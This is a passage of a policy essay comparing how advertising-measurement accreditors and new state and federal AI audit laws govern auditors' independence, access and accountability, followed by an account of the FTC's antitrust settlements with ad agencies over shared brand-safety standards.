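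In September 2026 the council revoked accreditation for Nielsen's portable radio meters in Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Jacksonville (Coats, *Nielsen PPM Accreditation Revoked in Four Major Markets*, 2026). It also denied accreditation in 18 other markets (Jacobson, *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets*, 2026). Nielsen also uses the meters to help estimate how many people watch television together, so the problem may reach beyond radio (MediaPost, *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets*, 2026).

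This record doesn't prove that the council would be as tough on a verifier. Nielsen's undercount cost television networks money, and the networks had many of the council's votes. When a verifier misses bots, the sellers of the ads gain at the advertisers' expense.

### The senators' letter

In February 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the council about the Adalytics report on ads that ran on a site known to host child sexual abuse material. Advertisers had used products from DoubleVerify and IAS, both accredited for "Ad Verification Processes". The senators accused accredited companies of pointing to their status to evade scrutiny, and the council of not making the scope of its approval clear (U.S. Senate, 2025). They asked how many accreditations the council had revoked for violations of its standards, and what it did about companies that misstated their status.

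The scope of accreditation is easy to misread. In their letter about it, the senators apparently judged the verifiers by a standard that their accreditation did not cover. To argue that the verifiers had broken the council's rules, they quoted its stricter 2018 standard, which covers pictures and sound. But the council audits the basic labeling of sites and pages against an older standard from 2012.

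The council responds to this kind of criticism by saying that it publishes the scope of its accreditations. Pinelli had already made that argument about YouTube. In *Policy for Accreditation Representations by MRC-Accredited Services*, published a year before the senators wrote, Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues (2024) told companies to describe their accreditation precisely, add disclaimers when they mention unaccredited products, and show the council their announcements in advance. A company whose accreditation is suspended or paused may not claim to have it. The council has since put every accreditation letter on its website.

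Publication helps a buyer who already suspects that something is missing, but most buyers see only a logo or a headline. In AdExchanger's *The TV Industry Wants Accreditation But Does It Want The MRC*, Ivie admitted there is "a lot of confusion out there" about what the council accredits. The article mentions iSpot, whose accreditation made headlines but covered only its count of how often national television ads aired, not how many people saw them.

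In October 2025 the council went further with a new policy, by Ivie and colleagues, that forbids verifiers to use the term "brand safety" for services that classify pages by text alone. After a six-month grace period, the council would stop renewing the accreditation of any verifier that still did so. This is a real penalty, and it addresses the right problem. Yet DoubleVerify's accreditation letter, dated five days before the grace period ended, covers statistics called "Brand Safe Ads" and "Brand Safety Floor Incidents" for a service that the council classes as basic labeling. DoubleVerify may have renamed them since. If it hasn't, its next renewal will show whether the council enforces the policy.

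### The Trustworthy Accountability Group

The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) certifies a company's practices, whereas the MRC accredits particular measurements. An ad exchange or an agency can earn a TAG seal without measuring anything. TAG has seals for fighting fraud, fighting malware and brand safety. It has let companies earn some of them by attesting to their own compliance. Other companies hire an outside auditor, such as ABC UK, to confirm their compliance. Self-attestation makes certification affordable for small companies, but it also lets careless companies attest to compliance they haven't properly checked.

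A verifier that displays badges from both the council and TAG may have passed fewer checks than a buyer would think. In addenda to its letters to DoubleVerify and IAS, the council confirms that its audit covers two of TAG's anti-fraud requirements, which are to filter traffic from a list of dangerous sites and from known data centers. It makes sense not to audit the same thing twice, but the second badge then adds no new evidence on those two requirements.

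TAG can revoke a seal, but it's hard to tell how often it does. The senators asked both TAG and the council to document past suspensions and revocations, according to AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM*. IAS says it is one of 34 companies with TAG's top "Platinum" status. That number would be more useful to buyers if TAG also published how many companies had applied and failed.

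### Voluntary schemes for AI

Brundage and colleagues want something like the MRC for AI auditors, with tiered certificates, endorsements for specialties, and a body that can revoke them. Existing voluntary schemes are narrower and check quite different things.

One AI certification comes from the advertising industry. In July 2025 IAS became the first company to receive the Ethical AI Certification from the Alliance for Audited Media, a nonprofit that advertisers founded in 1914 to check newspaper circulation. PPC Land reports that the auditors examined IAS's policies, risk management, bias controls and human oversight, and verified its quality controls for the data behind its models. ABC UK has since become a partner in the program (ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*).

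A company with poor oversight of its AI will probably make more mistakes, so these checks have some value. But PPC Land's account describes no test of how often IAS's classifiers are right. A company could pass with an excellent procedure for reviewing errors even if its classifier makes a lot of them. Half a year after the award, IAS withdrew its attention measurement, one of its products that use AI, from the MRC's process. No one has announced any change to its certificate for ethical AI. The account mentions no expiry date or grounds for withdrawing the certificate, and a client should ask about both.

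AEF-1 is a statement for AI evaluators, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and what it may disclose, but it does not grade the tests. METR volunteered the limits that OpenAI had placed on its inquiry. A less candid evaluator might not, and a common format would make omissions easier to spot. Because evaluators make the statement about their own work, there is no certificate to withdraw. If somebody discovered that a statement was false, the evaluator would risk its reputation.

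The AI Underwriting Company publishes the AIUC-1 standard and ties it to insurance for AI agents. Two of the company's staff contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues. The standard covers matters such as security, reliability and data handling in agents that businesses buy, so it is more useful to a hospital choosing a product than to someone worried about a frontier developer's secret training runs. A certificate lasts a year, during which there are further technical tests, and a company can lose its certificate if it stops meeting the standard.

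Insurance adds a sanction that the MRC lacks. If an agent fails a new test, the insurer can raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy. It has a reason to do so because it pays for the accidents, whereas the MRC loses nothing when an accredited verifier misses a bot. But a company that earns money from both a standard and the insurance linked to it may not want a standard so strict that few customers qualify. Buyers could better judge whether the standard is too lenient if they knew how many applicants failed and how often certified agents later led to claims.

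None of these schemes yet gives an AI auditor much to lose. Losing a certificate would hurt only if someone required it, such as an insurer, a large customer or one of the states that plan to register AI auditors. Accreditation would also need more frequent review than the MRC's annual audits, which suit a ratings panel that changes slowly, because a frontier developer may release several models in a year. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. The same rule could apply to an auditor's accreditation. If the only two biologists at an auditing firm resigned, its endorsement for testing biological risks would end that day, and the firm would have to hire replacements and pass a new test to get it back.

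## Laws on who may audit AI developers

No law required the shoe company to hire a verifier, and verifiers decide for themselves whether to seek accreditation from the Media Rating Council. In AI auditing, legislators are already writing rules for auditors, though very few auditors exist. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor. Two months later California passed rules on who may sell AI audits, but it did not require anyone to buy one.

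### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6. The state Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that trains an equally powerful model but has less revenue is therefore exempt.

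From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. Starting the same day, each developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year. A company that reaches the thresholds later gets 90 days to comply.

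The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer clearly counts, but it is less clear whether selling the developer monitoring software or depending on its free credits does.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. But no state body checks this, and the Act creates no license that the state could revoke. A license alone might not help much, since Gujarat's auditors were certified under the old rules and still often falsely reported compliance.

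Auditors in Illinois may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may make them work on its premises and forbid notes and copies. These restrictions are a sensible precaution against theft, but they could make an audit much harder. METR relied on AI to read most of the evidence at OpenAI. An auditor that can't take copies would probably have to run the AI on the developer's computers, and perhaps use the developer's own model. The Act also refers to "materials" without mentioning staff or models, so a developer could dispute whether the auditor may interview an engineer or run a test.

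The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

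DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Illinois officials could therefore have to ask the developer for it, as Liam Byrne had to ask Anthropic for METR's full assessment. But the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours, so a bad audit would probably hurt it more than the fine.

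### Auditing a company against its own promises

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the Act but calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. MRC accreditation has a similar limit.

The arrangement also rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every model for four weeks before release, but once gives them only three. Another writes that it "may" consult outside experts and consults nobody. The auditor might have to report a deviation by the first developer, while the second gets a clean report. According to the NYU center, several existing frameworks already contain wording like the second developer's. Developers therefore have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer before 2028. Anyone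 can check for this by comparing versions.

However, the audit covers the Act's whole section on frameworks, not only the framework itself. That section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows redactions only when necessary for reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, left out the company's private doubt about how much AI had sped up its research. An auditor under the Illinois law would have seen both the public and private versions, and would have to consider whether the published claim was misleading if it counted as a statement about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could reply that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith, which the Act accepts as a defense.

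### California's two laws

An earlier version of California's 2025 law on frontier AI would have required annual audits, but the final law did not. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, no requirement for independent AI audits had become law in the state by July 2026, "despite numerous attempts". The committee thought a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups might explain why. In it, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked both standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. California therefore wrote rules for auditors before requiring any audits.

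Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on September 9. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The deadline applies only to the rules, so the first designations may come later. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the amount does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

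The July version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to set safety standards for AI. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The enacted law drops the commission and requires the agency to convene working groups to advise it on standards. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

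SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO, but it may give companies that do an advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer worried about lawsuits may therefore want an audit, and would prefer a favorable one. A jury could judge such a report better if it also knew how often the auditor had found serious faults.

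The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the framework that California's 2025 law requires would probably count, but METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating probably wouldn't. An audit done only to satisfy Illinois law presumably wouldn't count either.

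An auditor can register without passing a test of competence. It supplies its contact details, a description of its services in at most 500 words, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in their advertising, and customers may well take the numbers for a mark of quality.

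AB 1405 has much more detailed conflict rules than the Illinois law. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, so if Apollo Research built a developer's monitoring system, it could not then audit that system. An auditor also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the developer, had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterward, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

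Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards, which should help large accounting firms enter the market. Small organizations may find it harder to enter because the law lets the agency charge registration fees up to the program's reasonable costs. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year.

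### Proposals in New York and Washington

New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. According to the NYU center, its legislature passed an audit requirement as part of a law on frontier AI, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill referred to committee on July 29, would restore the requirement. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier with which they had no financial ties. After that, they would have to choose a state-accredited one. The state could revoke an accreditation and bar a verifier's staff from joining a developer for some time after leaving the verifier.

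The New York bill has the strongest publication rules of these measures. The verifier would publish the summary of its report, whereas in Illinois the developer does. The verifier would also have to report whether the developer's redactions were justified and whether any of the developer's statements to the public or the government were inconsistent with its own findings. State officials could inspect the unredacted report.

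U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would make large frontier developers hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and, unlike an Illinois auditor, would also have to assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, review their results and discipline those that broke the rules. The draft would also restrict some state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

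In June, the draft Great American AI Act looked unlikely to become law. The sponsors released it for comment before introducing a bill, as the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get through the House. Any bill not enacted by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. If a similar law did pass, developers could satisfy the Illinois Act by complying with it, provided its audits were at least as strict.

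Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to go further than any of these measures. In a June essay that the California committee quotes, he compares frontier models to airplanes and calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, with power to block or reverse a release that fails. Neither the Illinois law nor the two in California gives an auditor that power. In its policy framework, Anthropic also proposes that evaluators publish their own reviews, including their opinion of the developer's redactions.

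The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible, what it would cost the state, and whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. If the commission favored such a system, it also had to consider licensing. Its report was due on November 1, 2026.

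### How the rules compare

| | Illinois (law) | California (two laws) | New York (bill) | Congress (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year | Large frontier developers, twice a year |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer | The company that wants an audit | The developer, from an accredited list after 2028 | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
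| What the auditor may see | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the company agrees to show | All materials reasonably necessary; the state defines the access | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
| Who can remove an auditor | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | A state office | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| What becomes public | Summary and redacted report, from the developer | Details about registered auditors, but no audit results | Summary, from the verifier | Combined findings from many audits |

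All four let the company choose its auditor, which was the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat. The federal and New York lists would keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer could still pick the most lenient auditor on the list. None assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund.

The laws' start dates also leave a gap. Illinois audits begin in January 2028, a year before California can bar unregistered auditors and before New York's accreditation would become compulsory. During that year, an Illinois developer could hire a firm that no government had examined. A careful developer could choose an IVO from California's list, if any have been listed by then.

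The European Union relies instead on a scientific panel of 60 public experts, appointed in June. If a general-purpose model poses a specific danger at EU level, the panel can, according to TNW, issue a "qualified alert" that lets the European Commission start using its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The company under investigation neither chooses nor hires the experts. But the panel does not audit developers on a schedule and has no annual audits to draw on, so it may not learn of problems that warrant an alert. At least 80% of its members must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries, whereas most of the leading developers and their evaluators are American.

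### Whether there will be enough auditors

NetChoice and two other technology industry groups opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that its audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, no auditing methods and no settled safety standards. The NYU center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for expertise and methods. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

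Finding enough auditors looks manageable. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, so six people could do ten studies of that size in a year. An Illinois audit covers more than METR's single question, but even if it took five times as much work, 30 people could audit ten developers a year. Accounting firms could supply many of them, since part of the job is to check whether a company followed its written procedures.

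The Illinois law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking procedures, but nobody has them for judging whether a biology test was demanding enough or a safeguard strong enough. This gap is less of a problem for the Illinois law, which mostly requires auditors to check procedures, than for the federal draft, which would require them to judge whether safeguards are adequate. The NYU center suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency publish nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

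Writing standards early also has drawbacks. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who work in or know the field of AI assurance. The interviewees wanted standards for consistency, but some said that standards in practice often limit what an assessment covers and achieves. They expected AI assurance to become a profession mainly through regulation and market demand. They disagreed about who should accredit practitioners and warned that certification might not make assessments more effective. Bogen later told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected.

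### Two earlier audit mandates

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them audited for racial and gender bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, less than 5%.

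The other 373 may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. Each employer decides whether its tool does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law. In a 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

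A shortage of auditors does not seem to be the main reason for these results. Employers could decide the law did not apply to them, and the city rarely challenged them. The NYU center's argument that demand will create auditors depends on companies believing they have to buy an audit.

Illinois should do better on this point, because its thresholds are numerical and only a few well-known companies will meet them. From January 2027 those companies must also file a disclosure statement with the state, so officials will have a list of them a year before the audits start. But developers still decide what to promise in the framework, and a vague one could leave auditors with nothing substantial to check even if every developer complied.

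The European Union's Digital Services Act, which the law firm Cooley mentions as a parallel, is closer to the Illinois law. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission designates the companies by name, so none of them can decide for itself that it is exempt. Audit reports for the first 19 designated services began to appear in late 2024, about two years after the law came into force. Large accounting firms wrote many of the reports.

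This supports the NYU center's reply to the industry groups, because auditors did appear once identifiable companies had to hire them, and the lead time was similar to that in Illinois. But it is much weaker evidence about the quality of the audits. The number of published reports shows how many platforms found an auditor, but to learn how many auditors were right, someone would have to repeat part of their work.

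### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to do such checks, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Firms that audit American public companies have had to register with the board, which inspects a selection of their audits without waiting for a complaint and can fine or ban the firms.

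Complaints are a poor way to find lenient AI auditors. Under AB 1405, the California agency may investigate a registered auditor after someone reports a violation. But the audit report goes to the company that paid for it, and a company that gets a clean report it didn't deserve has no reason to complain. The auditor's own staff are most likely to know that an audit was lenient. The law sensibly forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report misconduct, but relying on one of them to come forward is risky.

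The law also requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, so an overseer could inspect it. If ten large developers each had one audit a year and an overseer repeated a random fifth of them, it would repeat two audits a year. An auditor that did one audit a year would have about a 67% chance of having at least one repeated within five years. That might be enough to deter carelessness if the penalty were serious.

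The federal draft comes closest to creating such a body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would receive every audit's results and could suspend or revoke an IVO's license. It would also evaluate AI systems itself, so it could sometimes compare an IVO's findings with its own. But the center would depend on developers' cooperation for some of that testing, so it might hesitate to embarrass an auditor hired by those developers.

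An overseer would be cautious about banning auditors in a small market. If only five firms were qualified to audit frontier developers, banning one might leave its clients unable to get the audit that the law required. The overseer would need penalties short of a ban. It could publish the reasons an audit was bad, make the auditor pay for someone else to repeat it, or stop the firm from taking on new clients until it had passed an inspection.

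## Common safety standards and competition law

Illinois expects AI auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but no such standards exist for much of the work. The people best placed to write them work for developers and auditing firms that compete with one another, and competitors who agree on a standard can break competition law. The largest ad agencies have settled accusations that they did so by agreeing on a shared list of content that no advertiser should support.

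### Why a market wants one standard

Suppose six agencies each define hate speech differently, and five platforms must report on it to all six. The platforms must produce 30 sets of figures between them, when a common definition would require only five. An advertiser also can't compare its agency's results with anyone else's. A common definition would fix this and make it harder for a marketing manager to shop for a lenient verifier.

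The legal risk comes from the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the best-known example, but competitors can also break the law by agreeing on quality. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors can't excuse a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

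Competitors may write technical standards together, and courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. Agreeing on what "hate speech" means carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself what to do about it, but much more if the companies also agree on whom they will refuse to deal with.

### The brand safety floor

The *Dentsu Complaint* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agencies did. It is a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, and it relies heavily on the industry's own emails and slides. The FTC chose which ones to quote, and no court has tested its account because the agencies it sued settled the day it filed.

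In April 2018, a year after the YouTube boycott, the six largest agency groups formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau inside the 4As, their trade association. The groups were WPP, Publicis, Dentsu, Omnicom, Interpublic (IPG) and Havas. A vice president of the 4As said publicly that on safety, "media agencies have to put competition aside".

That September the bureau published two documents that used the same content categories, such as online piracy and spam. The Brand Safety Floor described the content in each category that was "not appropriate for any advertising support". The Brand Suitability Framework gave the industry a shared vocabulary for sorting content into low, medium and high risk, and let each advertiser decide how much risk to accept.

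The bureau had no power over the platforms. A participant from GroupM, WPP's media-buying arm, compared it to "a police force, but with no laws to apply". In June 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, which represents companies that buy ads, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). All six agency groups were founding members, and GroupM joined its steering team. In November 2019 the bureau asked GARM to make platforms and publishers promise complete protection from content below the floor.

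GARM published its own version of the floor in September 2020. It kept a category for "debated sensitive social issues", which put irresponsible treatment of them below the floor if it demeaned a group or incited conflict. People can usually agree on whether a site offers pirated films, but they may well disagree about whether an article on immigration is irresponsible. Misinformation was even harder. The agencies discussed it in July 2020 but put it off, and GARM did not add it until June 2022.

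In the most damaging email, from November 2021, GARM's leader suggested that the new category include "willfully misleading" content, and told a GroupM executive that someone had given the conservative site Breitbart as an example of how a publisher can mislead by selecting facts. GARM adopted the suggestion. Even if Breitbart did mislead its readers, a rule is hard to defend as neutral when its drafters had a particular outlet in mind. A month earlier, GARM's leader had reminded the agencies that "the first rule of Fight Club" is not to talk about it. He may have been joking, but the FTC quotes the line as evidence of secrecy.

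### X's lawsuit and the end of the alliance

In July 2024 the staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing GARM of collusion. X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies in August, alleging that they had used GARM to organize an illegal boycott after Elon Musk bought the platform. GARM dissolved on August 9, citing "recent allegations". Four days later GroupM told business partners that it would keep following GARM's standards.

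On March 26, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit, ruling that X had not shown any harm under federal antitrust law, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). A company suing under this law must show "antitrust injury", meaning harm from reduced competition. Losing customers to a rival is not enough. Boyle wrote that X complained only that its "customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", according to Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods. The same court dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, partly because Rumble had sued in the wrong place, as JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* explains.

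X has appealed the dismissal. It settled with the World Federation of Advertisers in July, and the two said the agreement "resets the relationship" (TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026)). But its case against ten advertisers continues, and the Justice Department has taken X's side, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). In November the advertisers asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

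GARM had been closed for 19 months when Boyle ruled. A lawsuit can therefore shut down a standards body even if the critics who brought it later lose, which should worry the small nonprofits that evaluate AI.

### What the FTC's orders forbid

The FTC has had more success than X. It approved Omnicom's purchase of IPG on conditions that it made final in September 2025. On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu and filed settlements with all three. They sued Havas on June 30, as the FTC's *Notice of Related Case* (2026) shows, and Havas settled on similar terms. A federal court approved all four settlements, so every member of the original six is now under an order.

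The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) contains WPP's terms, and WPP admits no wrongdoing in it. Its main restrictions depend on three "Covered Bases": political or ideological viewpoints, including any view about whether news is accurate or counts as "misinformation"; whether a publisher follows journalistic standards set by someone else; and commitment to diversity, equity or inclusion.

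| What WPP's media agency does in the United States | Under the order |
|---|---|
| Agrees with a rival agency to limit business with a publisher over its news or its political or social commentary | Forbidden |
| Places ads using its own list of sites that it considers misinformation | Forbidden |
| Chooses sites by an outside rating of their journalistic standards, without a client's instruction | Forbidden |
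| Agrees with an outside party to turn away advertisers because of their politics | Forbidden |
| Follows a list that a client has expressly asked for, even a political one | Allowed |
| Offers that client's political list to another client | Forbidden |
| Keeps ads off fraudulent content | Allowed |

So the shoe company can still avoid Breitbart, or every site with a poor reliability rating, but it has to give the instruction itself.

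The settlements' ban on agreements between agencies covers only news and political or social commentary. This is narrower than the FTC's April announcement, which said the settlements would prevent agreements to "set common brand safety standards". A shared rule against piracy sites would probably not violate the ban, but it would still have to satisfy ordinary antitrust law.

The order lasts ten years, and for the first five a monitor checks that WPP complies. WPP chooses and pays the monitor, but the FTC's staff must approve the choice. WPP cannot dismiss the monitor without the staff's consent except for serious misconduct. The monitor has full access to people, information and facilities, and no confidentiality agreement can stop the monitor from reporting to the FTC. Illinois could have used these terms for its AI audits, because they let a company pay its auditor while making it hard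 for the company to choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.

### Did the agencies stop competing on safety?

According to the FTC, agencies used to compete over how well they balanced safety against reach and price. In 2017 Omnicom had a scorecard that plotted each client's risk against its cost. In 2019 Publicis prepared a brand safety guide because WPP had published one, and a Publicis executive wanted to include "a lot more action" and share the guide only with staff and clients. The FTC argues that the floor reduced this rivalry. A client that wants to advertise on a group of cheap political sites can leave an agency that avoids them, but it has fewer alternatives if all six agencies do. In 2023 the six groups handled about $81 billion (52%) of the $155 billion that American advertisers spent through media buyers.

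The legal principle is sound. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court said that competition improves "quality, service, safety, and durability" as well as price. It is less clear that the agreement denied the agencies' clients a choice they wanted. The floor was supposed to cover only content that almost every advertiser would reject. If it did, the agreement changed little, but the agencies also had little need for it. In a June 2020 report, WPP accepted that advertisers should choose the environments that suit them but said the floor "must continue to be observed", which suggests that WPP saw the floor as more than advice.

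The FTC also alleges that the floor caused "dramatic declines" in ad sales at conservative publishers accused of misinformation, but its complaint gives no figures. The timing alone is weak evidence that the floor was the cause, since advertisers may have left for their own reasons. The agencies' purchase records could settle the question. The floor was probably responsible if, after June 2022, the agencies' clients cut spending at sites the new category covered but not at similar sites outside it, while other advertisers kept buying on both.

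X's defeat does not refute this theory. X sued mainly the advertisers and had to prove that it had itself suffered the right kind of injury. The FTC, which as a government enforcer did not have to show injury to itself, sued the agencies for depriving advertisers of competition. The settlements do not prove the theory either, since Omnicom had a merger to complete and the other agencies may have found it cheaper to settle than to litigate.

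### Advertisers' choices and the FTC's politics

*The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, a response to the draft terms by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that the FTC misunderstood who makes the decisions. Agencies recommend where to place ads, but under the industry's model contract, advertisers set the safety rules in writing. This weakens the claim that six agencies controlled the market. But an advertiser with no firm view may accept its agency's default, and a common minimum standard would have made those defaults alike.

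In AdExchanger's *The FTC's OMG/IPG Consent Order Is Putting Politics Ahead*, Vanessa Otero called the same draft "toothless". Otero runs Ad Fontes Media, which rates news outlets for bias and reliability, and the FTC was investigating her company. She said agencies block sites for misinformation or hate speech, while the draft banned only decisions based on politics. The final terms closed much of this gap by treating a judgment that news is misinformation as a viewpoint. Jared Belsky, who runs an independent agency, told AdExchanger that only about 5% of a brand's budget goes to the discretionary buying that the order affects. If he is right, the floor could not have shifted much ad spending, which is also a problem for the FTC's theory.

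The text of the orders is the best evidence that they serve a political purpose. An order aimed only at collusion would forbid agencies to agree on safety rules, whatever the subject. These orders single out news and politics, and they also stop an agency from using its own list, even one it has never discussed with a competitor. The restriction on an agency's own list might be justified, because antitrust settlements often go further than the original offense to keep it from recurring. The clause on diversity is harder to explain. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026), a column by two antitrust lawyers at Proskauer, describes it as absent from the complaint's narrative.

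WPP must also report every year how many times each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested on political grounds. Public Knowledge warned that a similar requirement for Omnicom could expose clients to political attacks. An advertiser that fears such attacks may decide against excluding any publisher, even though the order allows it to do so.

### NewsGuard's case against the FTC

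NewsGuard sells ratings of how reliable news outlets are. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, accused it in November 2024 of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. In May 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC demanded records of almost all its work since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and then sued in February 2026, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

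NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for its journalism, in violation of the First Amendment, and objects to the Omnicom merger terms. FIRE, the free-speech group representing NewsGuard, says the FTC amended those terms to make sure they covered NewsGuard's ratings. MediaPost's *FTC Targets Brand Safety* likewise says the clause on journalistic standards appears to target NewsGuard directly. The FTC denies retaliating and says NewsGuard has not shown that the demand would deter an ordinary person from speaking, or that NewsGuard's speech caused the demand.

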